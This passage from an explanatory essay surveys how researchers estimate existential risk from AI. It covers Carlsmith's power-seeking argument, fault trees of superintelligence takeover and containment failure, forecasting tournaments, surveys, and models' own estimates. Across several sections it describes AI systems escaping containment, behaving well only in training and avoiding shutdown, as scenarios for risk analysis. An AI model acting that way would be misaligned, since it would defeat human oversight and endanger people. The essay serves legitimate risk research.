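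Premise 4 requires the world to have responded badly to earlier, smaller failures, which Carlsmith calls warning shots. The $1 trillion threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below $16 trillion, one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States. The step from there to premise 5 is very large, and Carlsmith gave it a probability of only 40%.

The result is a probability of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction because it includes outcomes in which large numbers of people could survive under AI systems they no longer controlled. Spreading the figure evenly over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070 gives a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year, but this is misleading because the danger cannot begin until advanced agents exist.

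### How much the inputs matter

The model multiplies its probabilities together, so halving any one of them halves the answer. Small changes in the same direction across several premises have a much larger effect.

| Inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| As published | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each 10 points lower | 1.8% |
| Premises 1 to 5 each 10 points higher | 12% |
| Premises 1 and 2 certain, the rest as published | 9.9% |
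| All six at 46% | About 1% |
| All six at 86% | About 40% |

Carlsmith ran a similar test with his own low and high values and got results from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of about 40 if one thinks each premise is slightly less likely than not and the other thinks each is very likely.

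Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and twelve are public. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist. Their estimates of the final probability ranged from far below 1% to well above 50%. Open Philanthropy later paid superforecasters to answer nearly the same questions.

### Does splitting the outcome bias the answer?

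A common objection to such calculations is that they commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who gives each step 90% gets 53% with six steps and 12% with twenty, even if the extra steps only describe the same events in more detail.

Dependence between the steps can also pull the answer down. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over the two cases, every one of these premises looks 45% likely, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But the correct answer is the average of the two products:

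$$\tfrac12(0.8^3)+\tfrac12(0.1^3)\approx26\%.$$

The analyst didn't update each probability on the earlier premises being true. If premise 3 is true, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of premise 4 should rise to 72%. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of premise 5 should rise to 79%. Multiplying 45%, 72% and 79% gives 26%. The formula is sound as long as the analyst estimates each probability as if all the earlier premises were true, but people find it hard to imagine a world where several alarming things have already happened.

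Carlsmith knew of both problems and tested for them by rewriting the argument with three premises, which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He also rewrote the argument in terms of things going well and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that these tests were weak, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His better reply is that some outcomes do depend on many conditions, which a short argument or a direct guess at the conclusion can hide.

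Nate Soares, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021) to treating the danger as a chain, when it might be more natural to think of many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Another reviewer argued that the report should have been framed around reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than around avoiding catastrophe. If reaching that state takes four achievements, each with an 80% chance, the chance of success is only 41%.

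Like Carlsmith's, that calculation multiplies the probabilities of a series of conditions. It gives a much higher risk because its conditions are the ones needed for safety, and it counts every other outcome as failure. Listing what would have to go wrong makes sense if ordinary testing and commercial caution would keep AI under control without any special effort, while listing what would have to go right makes sense if control would be lost by default.

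Reviewers who gave low estimates thought the premises too generous, and several premises do contain more than one claim. Premise 5, for example, requires AI systems to overcome the human response, take power from nearly everyone and keep it permanently. Someone who gave each of those parts 60% would put the premise at 22%, not 40%, and the final answer would fall to 2.8%. If 22% seems much too low for the premise as a whole, splitting it has introduced the bias that Yudkowsky warns about. If 22% seems reasonable, the original 40% understated the difficulty.

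Carlsmith himself had reasons to suspect his estimate was too high. The argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed it with had chosen to work on the problem because it worried them. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out some routes to the same outcome. Someone might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or less advanced systems might seek power. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to seize power.

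### Fault trees

A fault tree can represent both chains of events and alternative routes to the same outcome. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It produces ever more capable successors, and one of these gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.

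At the top of the tree, an AND gate joins two events: a superintelligence gains this advantage, and it uses the advantage to cause a catastrophe. Another AND gate under each event joins three conditions, making six in all:

- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
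- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

If any one condition is missing, this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. So far the model has the same form as Carlsmith's, but the lower levels contain OR gates. For instance, people might build a seed AI by emulating a human brain or by designing something new. Emulation also has an AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital description and running the simulation.

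Analysts use such a tree to find its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together are enough to cause the event at the top, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. As Barrett and Baum describe it, the branch for building a seed AI has seven minimal cut sets. One consists of brain scanning, translation and simulation, and the other six contain a single event each, such as building a program that specialises in AI research. Blocking brain scanning would remove only one of the seven routes to a seed AI, but preventing containment from failing would block every route in the whole tree, because containment failure is one of the conditions required by the AND gates at the top.

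Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they judged that doing so rigorously would take much more research. For example, the branch for human attempts at safe goals, one of six in the model, contains 30 basic events, because it covers three approaches to safety that could each fail for five kinds of reason, either before or during the AI's self-improvement.

The choice of gates is also uncertain. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, and they could not say whether one would be enough or all four would be necessary. They therefore marked the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough for safety, all four must fail, and the probability is

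$$0.3^4\approx0.8\%.$$

If safety requires all four, a single failure is enough, and the probability is

$$1-0.7^4\approx76\%.$$

Choosing the right gate affects the result more than any plausible adjustment to the 30%. An analyst can assign each version a probability and average the results, but the average (about 38% if the two versions are equally likely) is far from both.

It's easy to confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if measures to contain the finished superintelligence fail. In the next sentence, they restate this with an "and", so that the AI must become superintelligent and then escape containment. Only the second version fits their definition, under which either kind of measure is enough to stop the AI. If each kind independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is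 75% with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate.

Multiplying the extremes of the input ranges exaggerates the spread of the result, so analysts usually have a computer draw a value from each range, calculate the result and repeat this thousands of times. Carlsmith tried this with his six premises, and it narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but he warned that the sampling missed some of the correlations between the premises.

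Positive correlation between failures raises the probability at an AND gate and lowers it at an OR gate. If two failures each have a 50% chance, the probability that both happen (AND) is 25% if they are independent and 50% if they always happen together. The probability that at least one happens (OR) falls from 75% to 50%. Treating related failures as independent can therefore make a tree underestimate the risk in one branch and overestimate it in another.

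The two models also use different definitions of catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic. Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that a permanent, unintended loss of power would be catastrophic. His estimate would probably include a well-meaning AI that ruled humanity forever, which Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out.

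### A map of the disagreements

Reviewers who choose different gates or leave out different branches cannot settle their dispute by comparing numbers. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to diagram such disagreements. The project extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, using published work and discussions with experts. The new diagram links each contested claim to the claims that depend on it, and to the research or policy proposals that would make sense if the claim were true.

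The project also built software that can accept probabilities. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter on automating this kind of work, describes a demonstration version that included Carlsmith's model as an "inside view", an estimate based on how the catastrophe would unfold. The program weighed this against an "outside view", based on comparisons with other cases. If the inside view gave 10%, the outside view gave 1% and a user trusted them equally, the combined figure would be 5.5%. The project planned to get the inputs from experts, but had carried out little of that stage when it described the work.

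*Why They Disagree* (2025) supports the decision to map causes first. In 7,477 paired comparisons of views on existential risk from AI, an average of 37% of the disagreements were about causal models, or beliefs about what causes what. Another 25% were about forecasts, 16% about values and 3% about definitions. Only 19% were about facts, although factual claims made up 39% of the premises in the debate. If that is right, better data about current AI systems will not bring estimates closer together unless people also agree on what the data imply.

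### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that most work on the subject considers only one kind of causal path, the decisive catastrophe, in which an extremely powerful AI causes a sudden event that kills everyone or ends humanity's prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history", and places Carlsmith's argument in the same tradition.

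In an accumulative catastrophe, AI systems spread false information, make cyberattacks cheaper, put people out of work and help governments watch their citizens. None of these problems is large enough to threaten humanity by itself, but each weakens the institutions that would deal with the others. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

A single chain of premises is a poor way to describe a collapse that many combinations of events could cause. Suppose society faces ten possible disruptions, each with an independent 20% chance of happening, and collapses if at least four occur. There are 210 groups of four, and each is a minimal cut set. The probability of collapse is about 12%, but no particular disruption is necessary, so a list of events that must all happen can't represent the argument. If earlier damage means that three disruptions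 are enough, the probability rises to about 32%. The real process would be harder to model because one disruption could make the next more likely.

Carlsmith's argument is less tied to a single moment than Kasirzadeh's classification suggests. He adds up the damage from many AI systems and does not assume that one of them takes over quickly. But he counts only damage from systems that seek power in unintended ways, whereas much of the damage Kasirzadeh describes could come from systems doing what their owners want.

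However, her hypothesis needs its own support. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and long periods of bad government, and a series of setbacks is an existential catastrophe only if the final collapse is permanent. She gives no probability for either path.

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin recommends traditional risk analysis where one failure leads directly to the next. For systems with feedback, he suggests methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts use to find ways a system can become unsafe even when each part works as intended.

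### Methods from engineers and insurers

Since 2025, specialists in risk analysis have tried to bring this work up to the standard of nuclear and aviation safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published in December 2025, divides the task into two parts. Analysts first build scenarios that trace every step from a source of danger to the harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. By this standard, Barrett and Baum did only the first part. Carlsmith did both, but his six premises are too broad to show where a particular safeguard would help.

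A third kind of evidence is the test results that AI companies publish on what their models can do. The paper points out that an ability is only a source of risk. To calculate an expected loss from a model's score on a hacking test, for instance, analysts would also need to estimate who would use the model, against what target, and how much damage would follow.

The paper also examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst outcomes. Engineers can give such guarantees for a reactor because they designed and understand its parts. AI developers cannot yet do this because they only partly understand the inner workings of the systems that training produces. The paper therefore calls for research into AI designs that people could prove safe.

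In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on experience counts only the first group. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The two teams would repeat the process, moving more events from the third group to the second.

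American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional radiological attack on Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues describe the total loss over a period $t$ with a standard insurance model:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If the rate is constant and the losses are independent of it, the average loss per year is the number of events expected in a year multiplied by the average cost of one.

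Suppose the only kind of disaster on record happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If the scenario writers then describe a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the underwriters give it a 1 in 200 chance each year, the expected loss rises by $5 billion a year. An analyst who used only the historical record would have missed that $5 billion, out of a total of $7 billion.

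The two teams are kept apart because people who write a story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Each added detail makes the story less probable but often more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful pricing to reduce some exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. They don't claim to remove the uncertainty, since nobody can know how much remains unimagined. Insurance losses are also a poor measure of extinction, because no insurer could cover it and no one would be left to make a claim.

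*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, based on a workshop with 22 experts and dated September 2026, explains why engineering methods do not transfer easily to AI. The modern engineering approach dates to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard might succeed or fail. Carlsmith's six premises trace one path through such a tree. A complete tree would also follow the branches where a premise is false, including any that still lead to catastrophe.

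Both kinds of tree assume that analysts can identify the main ways a system might fail. This is reasonable for a reactor with known parts, but much less so for an AI system that people use for thousands of purposes and that can give wrong answers without any sign of error. The workshop report compares two approaches, estimating the risk of particular scenarios and using Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. It leaves open how to choose between them, how to check a model against reality, and who should build and audit it. It covers only misuse and some forms of loss of control, and it offers no estimate of its own.

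*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis of October 2026, also gives no probability. It uses the idea of tracing failures past a series of barriers, but does not follow the standard engineering procedure of scoring how often each failure occurs and how easily people can detect it. The path it describes runs from dangerous AI activity to real effects, widespread damage, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and finally a failure to survive or recover. Each step needs separate evidence. For example, showing that AI could cause a worldwide disaster would not show that scattered groups of people would be unable to survive it.

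The analysis treats permanent disempowerment as a separate path because disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People could hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back. Carlsmith's premise 4 requires $1 trillion of damage first, so his estimate would not include such a peaceful transfer.

The paper also defines a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

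$$G(t)=C_{\text{AI}}(t)-C_{\text{control}}(t).$$

It acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit. Even if both did, a growing gap between them would not show that control had failed, because existing safeguards might still have a wide margin. The equation is a short way of stating a question, and nobody can put data into it yet.

### Evidence from current systems

By 2026, AI agents could plan and carry out software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. This is most relevant to premise 1, which requires systems that plan, although the premise also requires them to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. It also supports premise 2, because Carlsmith's main doubt about that premise was whether agents would be useful enough to build, and companies now sell them.

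The evidence on premise 3 is less direct. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims that researchers can check. One is that AI systems develop goals that conflict with human goals. Another is that some systems will know they are AIs and be able to tell whether they are in training or in use. Such a system might behave well only in training, and so seem safe to deploy when it was not.

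An agent that broke its developers' rules to gain access to other computers would be relevant to premise 4, but it would meet the premise only if the damage were enormous. It would also be one of Carlsmith's warning shots, so it could lower the later risk if developers and governments responded well. Existing systems provide little evidence about premise 5, which concerns a struggle on an unprecedented scale, and premise 6 is largely a question of values.

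If premises 1 and 2 became certain and nothing else changed, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. But other inputs would probably change too. He gave premise 3 only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling AI, and researchers will have less time if advanced agents arrive early. Experience with today's systems might instead show that control is easier than he feared. With the first two premises certain, the overall probability would be 15% if premise 3 rose to 60%, and 5% if it fell to 20%.

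## Surveys, personal estimates and forecasting tournaments

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities that he had estimated himself. Other researchers ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, without breaking it into steps. At a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100 in an informal survey. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers, including the 2% for engineered pandemics that Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used.

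| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

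The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%, which suggests that respondents expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction was a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

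Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people took part. They also warned of two biases. Unpacking bias makes a danger seem more likely when someone spells out the particular ways it could happen. The availability heuristic makes events seem more likely when they come to mind easily, as catastrophes presumably do for people at a conference about them.

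In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gave a personal estimate of 1 in 6 for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists some of his figures by cause: 10% for AI whose goals conflict with human goals, 3.3% for engineered pathogens, 0.1% for nuclear war, and 0.01% for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The rest of the 1 in 6 covers other dangers, including unforeseen technologies.

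The survey shows what one self-selected audience believed in summer 2008. Ord's figures are his considered opinion, which he explained at book length, so readers can check his reasoning for flaws. Neither set of estimates is backed by a record of accuracy. When an expert in a later forecasting tournament cited Ord's book to support a forecast, a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

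### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks generally. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

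In the first stage, participants forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced about five million words of argument. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

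For short-term questions, the institute set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards people for reporting what they really believe. A common one charges a penalty equal to the square of the error. If someone believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $r$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $r$ equals $p$. A rule of this kind barely works for tiny probabilities, though. Someone who believes 20% and reports 30% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. Someone who believes one in a million and reports one in a thousand adds only about 0.000001, even though that answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

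Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward people for accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and only the predictions counted towards their score. In a separate experiment, Karger and his colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them short-term questions. The group paid to predict superforecasters' answers was about as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and both were more accurate than the group with no incentive. This supports the method for short-term questions, but on extinction it could reward people for predicting a shared mistake. The tournament's headline figures come from the participants' own forecasts, which carried no reward for accuracy.

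The table compares the results with the two earlier sources. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Figures from the tournament and the 2008 survey run to 2100, while Ord's run to 2120 and cover every kind of existential catastrophe. In the last column, the figures for single causes come from specialists in the relevant field.

| Cause | 2008 survey | Ord | Superforecasters | Experts |
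|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.5% |
| Natural hazards | – | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 19% | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

The pathogen figure comes from a separate survey held after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the question openly might spread dangerous information.

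Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 2.1%, and AI specialists put it at 12%. The totals over all causes were 9% and 20%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4%, but thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests they expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, compared with about one nuclear catastrophe in 54.

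The same division gives one in four for the AI specialists, not far from the superforecasters' one in six. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, which the specialists rated nearly six times as likely. They gave almost identical answers on natural hazards, which have the best historical record, and disagreed about dangers with little or no record. The agreement on natural hazards counts against a possibility Karger had raised, that experts overestimate every small probability.

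Several teams of forecasters doubted that an AI could or would kill everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups. It argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Other forecasters replied that an AI might cause extinction as a side effect, for example by reducing the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Some also argued that a single careless developer could be enough to cause it.

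Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only part of the gap. The median expert expected advanced AI in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from about nine to six.

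Although their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight, both groups chose AI when the institute asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers should go. They disagreed about how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Superforecasters ended up giving the largest share to nuclear weapons, and experts gave it to AI.

### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI specialist put it at 6%. By the end, these medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap had more than halved, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The change is hard to interpret because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks forecasts might have moved further if everyone had stayed.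 He also suspects that news about AI safety influenced the experts.

The mixed teams met online, with no required hours and nobody to help them find the source of a disagreement. Some participants complained that others had not engaged seriously. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent, but others reminded him of ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

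*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, suggests a less flattering reason why the forecasts did not converge. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Had they weighed the evidence impartially, months of shared arguments should have brought them closer together. Consistent with this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

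The institute tested the complaint about engagement in a second project, with 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The two groups barely converged, even though they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, largely understood each other's arguments by the end. More discussion might have helped in 2022, but this result suggests it would not have closed the gap.

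The project also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds, by asking participants how they would revise their estimates if each event did or did not happen. Based on their answers, even the best question would close only about one of the 25 percentage points between the groups on average. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

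Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Their estimates of the danger were much closer for the next thousand years than for the period to 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that one of a set of bad outcomes would occur in that time, including extinction and the death of half of humanity. If the hazard rate implied by the sceptics' 0.1% estimate for 2100 stayed constant, the risk over a thousand years would be only about 1.3%. The sceptics therefore seem to expect the danger to grow later, although the thousand-year question covered a wider range of outcomes, which accounts for some of the increase.

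### Checking the forecasts against events

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to each result that AI systems achieved on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

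| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

At face value, the four results favour the experts, but they were not independent. The same rapid progress in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who missed it would have been wrong about all of them. If the results had been independent, they would have been about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

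The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, which both groups expected to improve faster than it did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

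Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that existing trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not clearly beat the rule based on existing trends.

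The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-term accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust, but it found no meaningful correlation between their accuracy and how worried they were. Karger had noticed earlier that the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to short-term questions about its progress, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right.

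The experts' better results on AI are a good reason to trust them more about how fast the technology will advance, but a much weaker reason to accept the 3%. That figure also depends on questions that scores on a mathematics test can't settle: how people will use and regulate advanced AI, whether its goals will conflict with theirs, and whether anyone could survive if it turned against them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had foreseen the problem before the tournament began, writing in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the subject offers "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Even if humanity survives AI until 2100, that outcome will reveal little about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave it a 99.62% chance and the specialists 97%, so it is only about 1.03 times as probable on the superforecasters' estimate as on the specialists'.

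Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, are another possible guide. The specialists and superforecasters with the best scores gave lower risks themselves. The top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI specialists. Superforecasters scored better overall because they predicted one another's answers better, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

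### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had only 32 AI specialists. In a much larger survey in 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large probabilities.

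These answers are not comparable with the tournament's 3% because the question set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Other researchers in the same survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine, which is consistent with Sandberg and Bostrom's warning about unpacking bias.

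### A lower bar for catastrophe

In June 2026, two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. The groups questioned the experts anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, a procedure known as the Delphi method. The Australian trade publication IDM reports that the panel considered 24 kinds of risk and judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030.

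Those figures are higher than the 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that AI specialists gave in the tournament, but the Delphi study also set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It counted any event that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion (as Hurricane Katrina did), or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times a million deaths. Someone could consistently expect several catastrophes of the Delphi kind by 2030 and think extinction almost impossible.

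The list of risks was also broad, covering discrimination and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. When the researchers asked the panel to assume cost-effective countermeasures, its estimates fell for every risk but stayed above 10% for five and above 5% for all 24. The five were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. Under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years is intolerable, so the study is relevant to regulators even though it reveals little about extinction.

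### Asking the models

In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk put the 2023 survey's general question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied about five times as much. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

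This agreement is less impressive than it would be from 241 people who had studied the question separately. Language models learn from overlapping text, including published surveys and estimates of this risk, and developers then train them further in similar ways. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. He concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may reflect an average of what people have written.

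The value of extra opinions falls quickly when their errors are related. If $n$ estimates have equally large errors and any two of those errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. Nobody knows the true correlation, but similar training makes a high one plausible.

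Kauk did find patterns that simple copying would not obviously produce. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their best guess but raised the upper ends of their intervals. More capable models might assess what AI can do more accurately, or they might just be better at reproducing what worried experts have written. Newer models gave more similar estimates to one another, which fits either explanation. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

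### Anchors, tiny numbers and who answers

Estimates of the same outcome can differ by orders of magnitude. Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2120, while the researcher James Fodor, also in Hadshar's summary, gives 0.0005%, 20,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows results from a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

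One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The institute then gave the same people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". It presented no new arguments about extinction, but their median estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

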